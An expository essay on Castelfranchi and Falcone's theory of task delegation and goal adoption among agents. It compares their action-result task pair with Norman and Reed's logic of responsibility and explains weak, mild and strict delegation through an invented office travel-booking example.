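# Castelfranchi and Falcone's Levels and Kinds of Task Delegation

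## What the theory of delegation set out to explain

In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers in Rome, developed a theory of what happens when one agent delegates to another, relying on it to do something. They call the first agent the client and the second the contractor. An agent can be a person, a program or an organisation. Castelfranchi and Falcone classify delegations by how the two parties interact, how fully the client specifies the job and who checks the result. They also classify the contractor's help by how it compares with what the client wanted. They use these distinctions to describe how autonomous a contractor is.

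### The authors and their texts

Castelfranchi, born in Rome in 1944, became a permanent researcher in 1971 at the Italian National Research Council's (CNR) Institute of Psychology, which later became the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC). According to ISTC-CNR's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, his early work dealt with the semantics and pragmatics of natural language and the prevention of mental illness. Psychologists at the time spoke rather vaguely of "motivation". He wanted a notion of goal precise enough to put into a working model, and found part of it in cybernetics and control theory. His insistence on such notions contributed to his exchanges with computer scientists, including some of the founders of modern AI. Falcone had a technical background. ISTC-CNR's page *Rino Falcone* lists a degree in physics, a job in the Olivetti Voice Laboratory and a period as director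 of ISTC.

Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote all the main texts together, though the order of their names varies. They presented *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996) at a conference in Naples in September 1995. Three workshop papers followed: *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling* (1996) in Portland, Oregon, *On behalf of* (1997) near Siena, and *Delegation Conflicts* (1997) in Ronneby, Sweden. The journal article, *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, came out in 1998. They presented *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* at a Stanford symposium in March 1999, and published *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* in an IEEE journal in 2001. Their book *Trust Theory* (2010) sets out a general theory of trust.

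### Agents that pass tasks to each other

Castelfranchi and Falcone's first readers worked on multi-agent systems, the branch of AI concerned with programs that act with some independence and have to interact with one another. A mid-1990s survey of the field by Wooldridge and Jennings includes a scenario in which a program presents its user with a summary of the cheapest and most convenient travel options. Wooldridge and Jennings did not expect such programs soon. But researchers had already built prototypes that found and filtered information for their users, and they had long used air-traffic control to test groups of cooperating programs.

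In the symposium paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi describe most of these systems as cooperating in the same way. One agent issues a request, such as an offer, a proposal or an announcement that a job is available. Another agent answers with a commitment, such as a bid or a contract, and takes over the task.

This works well enough as a protocol, but it leaves out what makes a request worth sending. Before asking, the client must want some result, think that the other agent can produce it, and have a place in its own plan for what that agent will do. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted to start from these conditions, with what they call "much more basic notions" than the ones in use.

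The 1998 article gives three reasons for developing a theory of delegation. Castelfranchi and Falcone first point out that one of the most relevant notions of "agent" in the field defined an agent as something that carries out tasks on behalf of somebody. Nobody could say exactly what "on behalf of" meant without a theory of delegation. When an assistant buys a train ticket for a colleague, the purchase looks the same as one the assistant makes for a private trip. The difference has to lie in whose goal the purchase serves and how the assistant came to pursue it.

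Their second reason concerns autonomy, which they thought should rest on different kinds and levels of delegation. The third is that cooperation needs two complementary attitudes. The client delegates a goal, and the contractor adopts it. Most of the theory relies on this pair. The two attitudes explain what it means to act on someone's behalf, which is to pursue a goal because it is that person's goal. They also make it possible to measure a contractor's freedom against what the client delegated.

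In the symposium paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi go further and write that only a principled theory of cooperation will make it possible to understand cooperation among humans and to design it among machines, or between machines and humans. They say the theory must start from delegation and adoption and treat action in terms of plans. The "only" seems too strong for design, since by their own account engineers were already building cooperative systems out of requests and commitments. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that those engineers had no shared account of what a contractor should do when a request turns out to be incomplete or mistaken. Deciding that requires knowing what the client was trying to achieve.

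### Beliefs, goals and plans

An invented example will help explain the vocabulary. Anna must be in Milan by noon on Tuesday, and Ben handles travel in her office. Four trains arrive in time, and three hotels have rooms.

A belief is an agent's representation of how things are, and it may be false. Anna may believe that the trains are running normally on Tuesday when the drivers have called a strike. A goal is a representation of a state of the world that does not yet hold, and it guides what the agent does. ISTC-CNR describes goals in Castelfranchi's sense as "anticipatory representations of world-states capable of guiding the agent's behaviour". Anna may have the goal of being in Milan by noon. She may also firmly expect rain there on Tuesday, but the rain is not a goal because nothing she does aims at bringing it about. The definition is deliberately minimal and requires no particular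 feeling, so a program can have goals as long as it represents a target state and acts to reach it.

An agent can have more goals than it can satisfy. Anna might like both the cheapest train and the earliest, and these may be different trains. An intention is a goal that the agent has decided to act on. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) explain in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that intentions matter when one agent has to predict another. To count on another mind, the client has to believe that the contractor has decided to do the task and is stable enough not to drop it halfway. The paper links this picture of the agent to the belief-desire-intention approach, a standard way of designing software agents around these mental states.

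A plan is a set of actions that together should bring about a goal, and it can contain smaller plans, called sub-plans. Anna's plan for Tuesday includes having a ticket, getting to the station, riding the train and having somewhere to sleep. Having a ticket is an intermediate result with its own sub-plan, which is to compare the trains, pick one and pay.

A plan can include actions by people other than the planner. Anna's ride to Milan already depends on a train driver. If Ben buys the ticket, he carries out one of the actions in her plan, which makes it what Castelfranchi and Falcone call a multi-agent plan, one with parts for more than one agent.

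### Delegation and adoption

Falcone and Castelfranchi write that in delegation, an agent A "needs or likes" an action of a second agent, B, and so includes that action in A's own plan. A is trying to achieve a goal of its own through B's action, so A also has the goal that B perform it.

The further goal separates delegation from mere prediction. Suppose Anna knows that Ben will spend Monday afternoon booking a holiday for himself. She may be quite sure of this, but she has not delegated anything, because none of her plans suffer if Ben changes his mind. But if she is counting on Ben to get her the ticket to Milan and he forgets, her own plan is missing a step it needs.

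The phrase "needs or likes" also covers two different situations. In the first, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak dependence, the client could do the job alone but prefers not to. Anna can compare four trains as well as Ben can, but she has a talk to prepare. In the second, strong dependence, the client cannot do without the contractor, perhaps because only Ben can charge tickets to the office account. (Weak delegation is a separate term, for relying on something the contractor will do anyway.) Falcone and Castelfranchi expected software agents to be most useful under strong dependence, where the user lacks the up-to-date local knowledge, the expertise or the speed to act alone. This is one reason they took the contractor's initiative so seriously. A client who delegates for lack of knowledge often can't tell whether the contractor is doing the right thing, while one who delegates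 only to save time usually can.

Castelfranchi and Falcone write Delegates(A B τ) to mean that client A delegates task τ to contractor B. The task τ pairs an action with the result it should bring about. Because delegating is an action whose object is another action, they call it a "meta-action".

Adoption, written Adopts(B A τ), is the matching attitude on the contractor's side. An agent B adopts a goal when it has that goal "since and for so long as it is the goal of another agent". "Since" means that B has the goal because the other agent has it. Ben wants Anna to have a ticket because Anna wants to be in Milan. If Ben also has a meeting in Milan and wants the same train for that reason, their goals coincide, but he has not adopted hers. "For so long as" means that B keeps the goal only while the other agent has it. If the organisers cancel Anna's meeting and she no longer wants to go,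 Ben no longer has a reason to look at trains. If he carried on booking anyway, the goal would have become his own.

The definition does not specify Ben's motives. He may book the ticket because it is his job, because he likes Anna, or because he hopes for a favour later, and in each case he has her goal because it is hers. The definition also does not require the client to have a plan. Ben usually takes on an action because it is part of Anna's plan, but Falcone and Castelfranchi note that sometimes the client has only a need or a goal. Anna may know only that she has to be in Milan, without having thought about how to get there.

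### Why states of mind come first

Both definitions describe what is in somebody's head, without mentioning a message, a handshake or a contract. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a delegation is a set of mental states, such as beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments. These may belong to both parties or only one, and there may be no outward interaction between the parties.

Delegation and adoption can each occur without the other. Suppose Anna knows that Ben goes through the office calendar every Friday and books travel for anyone with a trip coming up. She enters "Milan, Tuesday noon" and thinks no more about tickets. Until Ben opens the calendar, Anna has delegated the booking, but Ben has not yet adopted her goal. Suppose instead that Ben hears about the meeting before Anna has thought about how to get there, and he reserves a seat so that she will have one. He has then adopted a goal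 of hers without any delegation on her part. *Levels and Kinds of Task Delegation* uses the term "contract" only when the two attitudes meet in an explicit agreement.

Castelfranchi's wider programme partly explains why the theory defines delegation by what agents believe and want, even though messages and agreements are much easier to observe. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) argues that the social action and minds of individuals are the real foundation of all social life, competition as well as cooperation. He counts the confusion of communication with social action among the field's errors at the time, and he criticises the idea that groups and organisations run on a "shared mind". On this view, one has to explain an agreement between two agents by what each of them believes and wants. Delegation could not help to explain an agreement if its definition already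 included one.

The client's mental state also matters in practice, because it determines how the client will react when the contractor fails. Someone who watched Anna at her desk on Monday, not booking anything, could not tell whether she was relying on Ben or had forgotten about Milan. If she was relying on Ben and hears that he is off sick, she will buy a ticket herself. If she had forgotten the trip, the news will not change what she does.

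The resulting notion of delegation is very broad. It covers Anna's reliance on Ben even if he has no idea that she is counting on him, though most people would hesitate to say that she had delegated anything to him. *Delegation as a communicative act*, a later logical study, excludes such silent reliance by treating delegation as something the client communicates to the contractor.

If delegation can exist entirely in the client's mind, the contractor also need not have a mind and only has to do its part. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that at this basic level a cognitive agent, meaning one with beliefs and goals, can delegate to a non-cognitive one. They treat trust, which they call the mental counterpart of delegation, in the same way. In *Principles of Trust for MAS*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) include reliance on objects and tools among the most basic forms of trust.

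Suppose Anna sets an alarm clock for Tuesday morning. Her goal is to be awake in time for the train, and her plan includes the clock ringing. She believes that the clock can do its job and that it will, just as she believes that Ben can book the ticket and that he will. Her grounds for the second belief differ. She relies on the battery to make the clock ring, but she relies on Ben's willingness to book the ticket. Castelfranchi and Falcone spell out this willingness for cognitive contractors: Ben has decided to do the task and is likely to stick to it.

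Only an agent with goals and beliefs can be a client, because without a goal it would have no plan for another's action to fit into. The clock may set off a chain of events on Tuesday morning, but it has no goals, so it does not delegate any of them to Anna.

Adopting a goal means having it because someone else has it, and the clock can't do that either. If the organisers cancel the meeting on Monday night, Ben can drop the trip and ask for a refund on the ticket, but the clock will still ring at the hour Anna set.

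## Delegating an action and delegating a result

Anna might ask Ben for an action, such as buying her a ticket for the 8:10 train. She might instead ask for a result, such as being in Milan by noon, and leave him to work out what to do. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a client cannot delegate either one without the other.

### The task as a pair

Falcone and Castelfranchi write the task as τ = (α, g) and call this pair the "real object of delegation". For the 8:10 ticket, the action α is Ben buying the ticket and the result g is Anna having it. They describe Delegates(A B τ) as an operator with four parameters because τ stands for both α and g. When Delegates(A B τ) and Adopts(B A τ) hold with the same τ, Ben has taken on exactly the task that Anna gave him. If he decides to get her a ticket for a later train instead, the two formulas need different task symbols.

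Falcone and Castelfranchi link α and g with two assumptions, which they do not argue for. The first is that delegating an action necessarily means delegating some result of it. The second is that delegating a result always means delegating at least one action that produces it, even if the client does not know what that action is.

The result g is usually a means to something else the client wants. Anna wants a ticket so that she can be in Milan for a meeting. Falcone and Castelfranchi draw the client's plan with its own result and place the delegated action and g inside that plan. They require that the execution of α and its result g both be goals of the client, so g does not include every effect of the action. Ben's purchase also takes money out of the office account, but Anna does not want the account to shrink, so that effect is not part of g.

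In their work on trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone treat the action α and the result g separately. They calculate a client's trust by multiplying three numbers: the client's confidence that the contractor is able to do α, that the contractor will do it, and that circumstances will allow α to bring about g. Anna may put the chance that Ben knows how to buy a ticket at 0.9, the chance that he will try at 0.9, and the chance that any seats are left at only 0.5. Her trust in him for the whole task is then about 0.4. If she considered only his action, it would be about 0.8, because she would leave out the chance that the trains are full.

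### Actions done for their own sake

An action can have a result even when nobody seems to want anything beyond the action itself. When a court clerk asks a witness to swear an oath, the point of the request is the swearing, but swearing also puts the witness under oath, which makes perjury possible. The oath therefore fits the pair of action and result. Its result is unusual because a witness can come to be sworn only by swearing, whereas Anna could come to have a ticket because Ben bought one or because a friend gave her one.

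Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) give a harder example in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*. Someone walks around the block to enjoy the sunshine and ends up back at the start, without having tried to bring about any state of affairs. Bench-Capon and Atkinson conclude that one can want or order an action without reference to its consequences, just as one can order a state of affairs without caring how it comes about.

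Bench-Capon and Atkinson had to change their own model to allow for this. An earlier version rated each move from one state to another by whether it promoted or demoted a value such as enjoyment, and the rating depended only on the two states. If an hour's walk and an hour at the desk left the world in the same state, the model rated them alike. In the new version, they can attach the value to the action itself.

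People delegate actions like this too. Suppose Anna cannot attend a memorial for a former colleague and asks Ben to stand through the minute's silence in her place. She may hope the family will notice, but she may also simply want him to stand there. It is hard to name a result she has delegated.

Falcone and Castelfranchi give an answer in passing in the symposium paper, while discussing how a client checks on a task. They write that controlling an action means verifying that its relevant results hold, "including the execution of ...". On this view, one result of Ben's standing through the silence is that he has stood through it. Anna delegates α, and g is the state in which Ben has done α.

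This keeps the assumption true but removes most of its content. Every completed action results in the fact that someone has done it, so no example could show a client delegating an action without a result. The assumption also no longer implies the interesting claim, that the client wants something from the action beyond the action itself.

Writing down a trivial result can still be useful, because the contractor can tell from g whether another action would do just as well. If g is that Anna has a ticket, Ben can go to a ticket machine when the website is down. But he cannot send flowers instead of attending if g is that he has stood through the silence.

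### Results that need no action

The assumption that delegating a result also delegates an action looks safer. Suppose Anna asks Ben only to get her to Milan by noon, which is one form of what Falcone and Castelfranchi call open delegation. She has still delegated whatever booking that takes, and she does not need to know how Ben does it.

Suppose Anna already has a hotel room and asks Ben to make sure it is still reserved on Tuesday. Nothing threatens the reservation, Ben does nothing, and the room is still reserved on Tuesday. Falcone and Castelfranchi cannot dismiss this as an unusual kind of result, because their definition of control covers states that an agent maintains as well as those it brings about.

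Falcone and Castelfranchi remark that a client who leaves the method open also delegates meta-actions, such as searching for a plan and deciding between alternatives. Ben has to find out whether the room is safe and whether he should step in. Anna has delegated those actions to him even if he decides to leave things alone. This is a better reply than saying that Ben's action was not cancelling the room, since everyone else in the office also spent the week not cancelling it, and Anna did not delegate anything to them.

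This reply does not quite fit the assumption as worded, which requires an action that produces the result. Ben's decision to leave the room alone did not produce the reservation. More accurately, a client who delegates a result delegates the job of finding out whether the result requires any action and, if so, taking it.

Ben might also ask a colleague, Carla, to buy Anna's ticket. If she does, Anna has her ticket although Ben has not bought anything. Ben has still acted to bring about this result, because asking Carla is an action. Falcone and Castelfranchi count delegating as a meta-action, so they could write Ben's part as Delegates(Ben Carla τ).

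The pair τ does not separately specify who must perform α, so if Anna asked for the purchase, it is unclear whether Ben has done what she asked. If she asked only to have a ticket, asking Carla was a perfectly good way for Ben to get her one.

### Separate operators for states and actions

In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) represent who performs an action. They start from what each agent is responsible for, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone start from what the client believes and wants. Norman and Reed build on a study of imperatives by the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who treated states and actions as equally basic.

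Norman and Reed's logic has two operators. S(x, p) means that agent x is responsible for achieving a state p, and T(x, α) means that x is responsible for executing an action α. Some of the possible worlds in their model contain only descriptions of states, and others contain only descriptions of who does what. A history moves from one state, through a set of actions, to another state. Because S applies to states and T to actions, a client can delegate either one alone.

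In Norman and Reed's logic, an agent is "responsible" only for what is actually the case, so S(Ben, ticket) implies that Anna has a ticket. In everyday English, Ben is responsible for the ticket from the moment he agrees to get it, even if he then forgets. Norman and Reed express that earlier duty as a social commitment, and they use S and T for what an agent actually sees to.

T(Ben, buy) does not imply that Ben does the buying himself, since he may order somebody else to do it. When the performer matters, Norman and Reed attach the performer's name to the action. They also allow an agent to be responsible for something not happening, which gives six kinds of responsibility. The table uses their terms, applied to Anna's trip.

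| What Ben is responsible for | That it happens or holds | That it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An action of his own | Performance: Ben himself buys the ticket | Forbearance: Ben himself does not cancel the room |
| An action by anyone | Assurance: someone buys the ticket | Interdiction: nobody cancels the room |
| A state | Establishment: Anna has a ticket | Prohibition: Anna is not without a room |

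The hotel room that needed no attention belongs in the right-hand column. Norman and Reed distinguish between Ben merely happening not to cancel the room and Ben being responsible for not cancelling it. Hamblin's idea of "whole-hearted satisfaction" helps explain the difference. An agent satisfies an order whole-heartedly if, at every moment after the order, the agent has a strategy for fulfilling it and does something that fits the strategy. The strategy need not settle every detail in advance. Ben's might be to leave the reservation alone unless the hotel writes, and then to answer at once.

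If the hotel never writes, Ben carries out this strategy without doing anything about the room. If he had forgotten Anna's request, she would still have had the same room on Tuesday, but he would have had no strategy. The outcome would only have matched the order, which Norman and Reed call extensional satisfaction.

This seems a better treatment than counting inaction as an action, but it can conflict with Hamblin's informal test, which Norman and Reed also quote. By that test, an agent has not satisfied an order whole-heartedly if one can say "It would have come about anyway". One can say that about the room even if Ben was watching over it all week, so he fails the informal test although he satisfies Anna's order by the formal definition. The formal definition seems right here, because Anna wanted someone to be ready in case something went wrong.

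### Acting through another person

Norman and Reed next ask whether an agent who acts through somebody else counts as having acted in person. An old legal principle, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, says roughly that whoever acts through another has acted himself. The logician Brian Chellas had turned the principle into an axiom, and Norman and Reed give a version for each of their operators. With A as the client and B as the contractor, they are:

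- QS: S(A, S(B, p)) → S(A, p)
- QT: S(A, T(B, α)) → T(A, α)

According to QS, if the client is responsible for the contractor's being responsible for a state, then the client is responsible for that state. According to QT, the same holds for an action.

Suppose Anna has authority over Ben and tells him to see that the ticket is bought. Her order creates a social commitment on his part. He forms a strategy, follows it and buys the ticket, which satisfies the order whole-heartedly. One of Norman and Reed's rules then yields S(Anna, T(Ben, buy)), meaning that Anna is responsible for Ben's being responsible for the purchase. Since whatever an agent is responsible for is the case, T(Ben, buy) follows. T(Anna, buy) also follows, by QT.

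So Anna and Ben are both responsible for the purchase, and the order relieves neither of them. But QT does not imply that Anna bought the ticket herself, so Norman and Reed's logic supports something weaker than the legal wording. If Ben passes the job to Carla, and Anna has not forbidden this, the same steps apply between Ben and Carla. All three are then responsible for the purchase, though only Carla made it.

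One might object that Anna can never be responsible for what Ben sees to, because he could always have refused. Norman and Reed point out that this follows from Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's logic of action, which assumes that every combination of choices by different agents is possible. Whatever Anna chooses, Ben can still choose not to buy the ticket, so she cannot see to it that he buys it. A formula like S(Anna, S(Ben, ticket)) is then always false, and QS never has anything to apply to.

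Belnap and Perloff's assumption is reasonable for control but seems too demanding for responsibility. A manager who orders an employee to falsify the accounts is responsible for the false accounts, even though the employee could have refused.

Norman and Reed are more cautious about what the contractor may do later. In their example, a consultant releases a psychiatric patient, who goes home and murders his family. They suppose the murders were possible if and only if the patient could be at home. They accept that the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible, which might support a charge of negligence, depending on what the consultant could have foreseen. They reject an alternative axiom that could make the consultant responsible for the murders themselves, because that would support much graver charges. Similarly, if Anna leaves the office credit card with Ben and he uses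 it to book himself a holiday, she is responsible for making the booking possible, but not for the booking itself.

### How far the accounts disagree

Near the end of their paper, Norman and Reed compare their operators with the action-goal pair. They attribute to Castelfranchi and Falcone the intuition that delegation must refer to "a specific act along with the outcome" that the act should produce. They consider their own model more flexible because it lets a client delegate an act without mentioning its outcome, or an outcome without specifying the means. They add that constraining the model could tie acts and outcomes together, but they see no need to do so.

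The comment is only partly fair. Falcone and Castelfranchi say explicitly that the client may not know which action will produce the result, so the act does not have to be specific. In such cases, α is little more than a placeholder for whichever action the contractor chooses.

*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007), a later paper which Castelfranchi co-wrote, gives formulas for delegation that name a client, a contractor and a result, without even a blank for the action. The contractor "sees to it that" the result holds by making some choice that guarantees it, so the action is still there as an unnamed choice. This covers even Anna's hotel room, though rather too easily, because in this logic everyone counts as seeing to whatever is bound to happen anyway.

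*Delegation as a communicative act* informally describes a client who intends the contractor to perform an action so that a goal will be achieved. Its formal definition of reliance keeps only the action and puts a formula that is always true where the goal could go. Authors who think of delegation in terms of both an action and a goal can evidently leave either one out of their formulas.

Pacheco and Santos proposed a logic of delegation for organisations in which agents hold roles. They require the client to transfer all the resources that the task needs. Norman and Reed object that this presupposes that the resources exist, that the client knows about them and that it can make the contractor use them. They attribute the requirement to a confusion between delegating an action and delegating a state. Only delegating a state can leave the method open.

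If Anna wants Ben to buy the 8:10 ticket, she can give him the office card. But if she asks only to be in Milan by noon, she can't know whether he will need a train fare, a hire car or a spare seat in a colleague's van. The objection to the requirement is convincing, but the diagnosis is less certain, because an organisation might insist on a fixed budget for every job to control spending while leaving the method open. In any case, the charge does not apply to Falcone and Castelfranchi, who expected clients to leave tasks open because they lack the knowledge to specify them.

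The pair (α, g) can also express the delegation of actions and of results, which Norman and Reed treat separately. If someone delegates only a result, α is whatever action turns out to be needed. If someone delegates only an action, g is the fact that the contractor has done α. So far, the two accounts differ only in notation.

Translating in the other direction is harder. Suppose Anna wants Ben to get her a ticket by buying one. Norman and Reed can write that Ben is responsible for the purchase and that he is responsible for her having a ticket. But both statements would be true if he bought a ticket, lost it and then got her another from a colleague, because the formulas don't require the purchase to produce the result.

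Lorini and colleagues found a similar gap in an influential definition of intention by Cohen and Levesque. Under that definition, someone who wants to visit a shoe shop on Saturday and wants it to be sunny all weekend would count as intending the sunshine. The definition requires the wanted result to hold after one of the agent's actions, but does not require the action to cause the result.

Norman and Reed deliberately leave the link between S and T undefined. What an action causes depends on how the world works, and they think a separate model of causation should supply that link. They consider an air crash that follows the failure of an automated control system. Whether the manufacturer, the designers or the maintenance engineers are responsible depends on what caused the failure, and a logic of delegation should not settle that by definition. This is a good reason to keep actions and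 outcomes apart when assigning blame afterwards, but it is less helpful to a contractor who has to decide whether a job is finished.

Suppose Anna tells Ben to pay for her ticket on the railway's website. He pays, but the site crashes and no ticket arrives. Norman and Reed allow that Anna may have delegated only the payment, in which case Ben has finished the task. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, she has delegated the payment together with the ticket it should produce, so the task is unfinished even though Ben has followed her instruction exactly. The disagreement is substantive but narrow. Falcone and Castelfranchi seem to be right about errands, since Anna would expect Ben to ring the railway. Norman and Reed's treatment is more natural for the minute's silence, because they can leave the result out, while Falcone and Castelfranchi have to count the act as its own result.

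## Weak, mild and strict delegation

The formula Delegates(Anna Ben τ) can hold whether Anna and Ben have made an agreement about the ticket or never mentioned it to each other. In their 1998 article, Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore treat the interaction between the agents as a separate dimension of delegation. In weak delegation, the client counts on something the contractor will do anyway. In mild delegation, the client induces the contractor to do it without an agreement. In strict delegation, the client and contractor agree explicitly.

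### Counting on what the contractor will do anyway

Suppose Ben books train tickets for the whole team before every conference. Anna is on the team, so she expects him to book hers and does nothing about it herself. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation and say that it rests on "exploitation". The client, here Anna, makes no request and has no influence on the contractor, Ben. She only has to recognise that he will do the task unprompted and that this will be useful, and then wait.

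In the symposium paper they list six conditions, plus one for contractors that have beliefs and goals. A is the client and B the contractor:

- (a) A has the goal of achieving τ.
- (b) A believes that another agent, B, has the power to achieve τ.
- (c) A believes that B will achieve τ in time.
- (c-bis) If B is a cognitive agent, A believes that B intends to achieve τ in time.
- (d) A prefers to achieve τ through B.
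- (e) A has the goal of achieving τ through B.
- (f) A has the goal of not achieving τ itself, and this goal depends on (e).

Falcone and Castelfranchi call conditions (a) to (d) the client's "potential for relying on" the contractor, which they equate with trust. Conditions (e) and (f) make up the decision to rely. On Friday morning, Anna may already think that Ben will book her ticket and that this would suit her, without having decided to leave it to him. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out in their paper on trust and probability that trust comes in degrees, while a client either decides to rely on someone or does not.

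"Preference" in (d) is a technical term meaning that the client believes that it depends on the contractor, either for τ or for a broader goal that includes τ, such as having both a ticket and a finished talk by Monday.

Condition (f) rules out hedging, which (e) alone does not. Suppose Anna expects Ben to book her ticket but also buys a refundable one, just in case. She fails (f), so by this definition she has not delegated the ticket to him, although many people would say that she is relying on him to some extent. The condition makes more sense in a theory of plans. A planner who leaves a step to someone else has to take it off her own list, or it will be done twice. Because (f) depends on (e), Anna puts the booking back on her list when she hears that Ben is off sick.

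Condition (c-bis) is harder to interpret. Suppose Anna's neighbour slams his front door at half past six every morning, and she relies on the noise to wake her. The neighbour has a mind but does not intend to wake her, so (c-bis) seems to fail in an obvious case of exploitation. Falcone and Castelfranchi let τ stand for the action, the result or both, so perhaps the neighbour only has to intend the action. He would then meet (c-bis) if he means to slam the door, but not if he is merely careless. Condition (c) would cover him either way. The extra condition suits contractors like Ben better, since he books tickets on purpose.

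Weak delegation also differs from "weak social action", a term from *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*. Castelfranchi bases weak social action on beliefs about other agents' minds, and strong social action on goals about their minds and actions. Under condition (e), even a client who delegates weakly has a goal about what the contractor does.

In the team booking example, Ben knows that Anna is in the team, but he may not know that she is counting on him. For all he knows, she has already bought a ticket. He has promised her nothing, so he doesn't have to book for her just because she expects it. If he decides that people can arrange their own trains this time, she can't accuse him of breaking an agreement, though she can blame herself for not checking.

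She may have a different complaint if booking for the team is part of Ben's job. He then owes the bookings to the office, and she can tell his manager that he missed one. But this complaint is based on Ben's agreement with the office, so a colleague who had never relied on him could make it too.

### Prompting the contractor without asking

Suppose instead that Ben books only for the people he thinks are going, and Anna suspects he has not thought of her. She uses mild delegation when she leaves the conference programme on his desk so that he will see her name and include her.

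Lorini and colleagues also express the distinction between passive and active delegation in logical formulas, and they draw their informal descriptions from the 1998 article. In passive delegation, which corresponds to weak delegation, the client exploits what the contractor does of its own accord. In active delegation, the client achieves the task indirectly, by inducing the contractor to do it. Active delegation is broader than mild delegation, which excludes agreements, because asking somebody outright is also a way of inducing them. In slides on the same work, they give the example of Gabriela, who either expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom or forces the flatmate to clean it.

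Whether a delegation is weak or mild can depend on the client's reason for acting. Anna might enter her trip in the office calendar, which Ben checks every Friday. If she does this out of habit and then counts on Ben to book the trip, her delegation is weak. If she does it to get him to book the trip, her delegation is mild, even though Ben sees the same calendar entry in both cases.

When Ben finds the programme, he learns that Anna is speaking in Milan and may conclude that she needs a ticket. He need not realise that she left it there to prompt him, and it would work just as well if he thought the organisers had sent it. He owes her no more than he did with the team booking, and if he does nothing he can fairly say that she never asked. Her plan can also fail in new ways, since a cleaner might throw the programme away or Ben might take it as an invitation to her talk.

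In this case, if Ben discovers that Anna has been steering him, he might complain that he would rather she had asked. He could hardly make the same complaint about weak delegation, because there she does nothing to influence him.

A hint can come very close to a request. Suppose Anna wants Ben to see the programme and understand that she would like him to book, and he does understand. This is little different from asking him, but he still has to accept before the delegation becomes strict.

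### Making an agreement

Now suppose Anna asks Ben to book her ticket and he says yes. This is strict delegation, in which the contractor adopts the client's task in response to a request or an order. The contractor knows the client is relying on it and accepts the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that the client and contractor very often negotiate first.

Castelfranchi and Falcone begin with the conditions that must hold before anyone makes a request, which they call the "potential for request of contract". The client has the goal of achieving τ, believes that the contractor has the power to achieve it and prefers to achieve it through the contractor. The contractor also believes that it has this power.

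Unlike in weak delegation, the client does not yet have to believe that the contractor will do the task. Anna may ask Ben to book her ticket precisely because she is quite sure he would never do it unasked. Ben's opinion of his own abilities now matters too, because he has to decide whether to accept. According to the paper on trust and probability, the client should also believe that the contractor is confident he can do the action. Castelfranchi and Falcone remark that it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself.

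After the agreement, Anna and Ben have mutual beliefs. Two people mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on.

A gap in any of these layers of belief can cause trouble. Suppose Ben replies by email, "Yes, will do." If the message lands in Anna's spam folder, Ben thinks they have an agreement and Anna does not, so both may buy a ticket. If she reads the message but Ben receives a mistaken notice that it never arrived, both believe that he accepted. He may still not book, because he expects her to have bought a ticket herself. Another email could clear this up, but it would raise the same doubt about whether it had arrived. Talking in person avoids the problem, since each can see that the other has heard.

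Falcone and Castelfranchi list ten things that the two agents mutually believe. Their lettering skips j and k, as the traditional Italian alphabet does:

- (a) A has the goal of achieving τ.
- (b) A believes that B has the power to achieve τ.
- (c) A prefers to achieve τ through B.
- (d) B believes that B has the power to achieve τ.
- (e) A believes that B will achieve τ in time.
- (f) A has the goal of achieving τ through B.
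- (g) A has the goal of not achieving τ itself.
- (h) B is socially committed to A to achieve τ for A.
- (i) B believes that A has the goal of achieving τ.
- (l) B intends to achieve τ for A.

Seven of these correspond to the conditions for weak delegation, although (l) goes further than (c-bis) because Ben now intends to achieve the task for Anna. Both agents also know about Anna's beliefs and goals, whereas Ben may know nothing about them in weak delegation. The new conditions are Ben's confidence in himself (d), his commitment (h) and his belief about what Anna wants (i).

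The list seems to contain a small slip. Falcone and Castelfranchi make (g) depend on (e), just as they made (f) depend on (e) for weak delegation. But in that earlier list (e) was the goal of achieving the task through B, and here it is the belief that B will achieve it in time. They probably meant (g) to depend on (f). This makes little practical difference, since Anna will look for a ticket herself if she either stops expecting Ben to book one or no longer wants him to.

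A social commitment is a commitment to another agent, which makes (h) different from the intention in (l). If Ben intends to go swimming on Saturday, he can change his mind without answering to anyone. But once he has told Anna he will make the booking, he owes it to her and would have to ask her to release him if he changed his mind.

The agreement binds Anna as well. Drawing on Castelfranchi's earlier work on commitment, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a client "entitles" a contractor to a task when both know that the client is committed not to oppose the contractor for pursuing it and not to be astonished by it. If Ben buys the ticket Anna asked for, she can't protest that he acted without permission. He can have this assurance only if he knows that she is relying on him.

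So Ben knows that Anna wants a ticket, is counting on him and does not plan to get one herself. He owes her the ticket, and if he forgets it, she can complain to him directly that he said he would get it. If he finds out on Friday that all the trains are full, she can't blame him for that, but she can blame him if he waits until Monday to tell her, because she stopped looking for other ways to travel when he agreed.

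### Why strict delegation requires strict adoption

Falcone and Castelfranchi define strict adoption as the counterpart of strict delegation. The agent being helped knows and accepts that the other has adopted its goal. They hold that strict delegation and strict adoption require each other, and they call the combined relation "delegation-adoption" or "contract".

When Ben accepts Anna's request, he adopts her goal, meaning that he takes it on because it is hers. She knows he has adopted it because he has told her, and she accepts the adoption because she asked for it. These are the conditions for strict adoption.

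Ben might also offer to book Anna a ticket before she asks. If she says "Yes, please", she knows about his adoption and accepts it. She also makes his booking part of her plan, and he knows that she is relying on him, so she has strictly delegated the booking.

This assumes that someone who accepts an offer also relies on it. Suppose Anna says yes out of politeness and buys a ticket herself. Ben believes that they have an agreement, but Anna does not have the goals in (f) and (g). To keep the claim that strict delegation and strict adoption always go together, Falcone and Castelfranchi would have to deny that the two have a contract. Ben could still reasonably feel that Anna had misled him.

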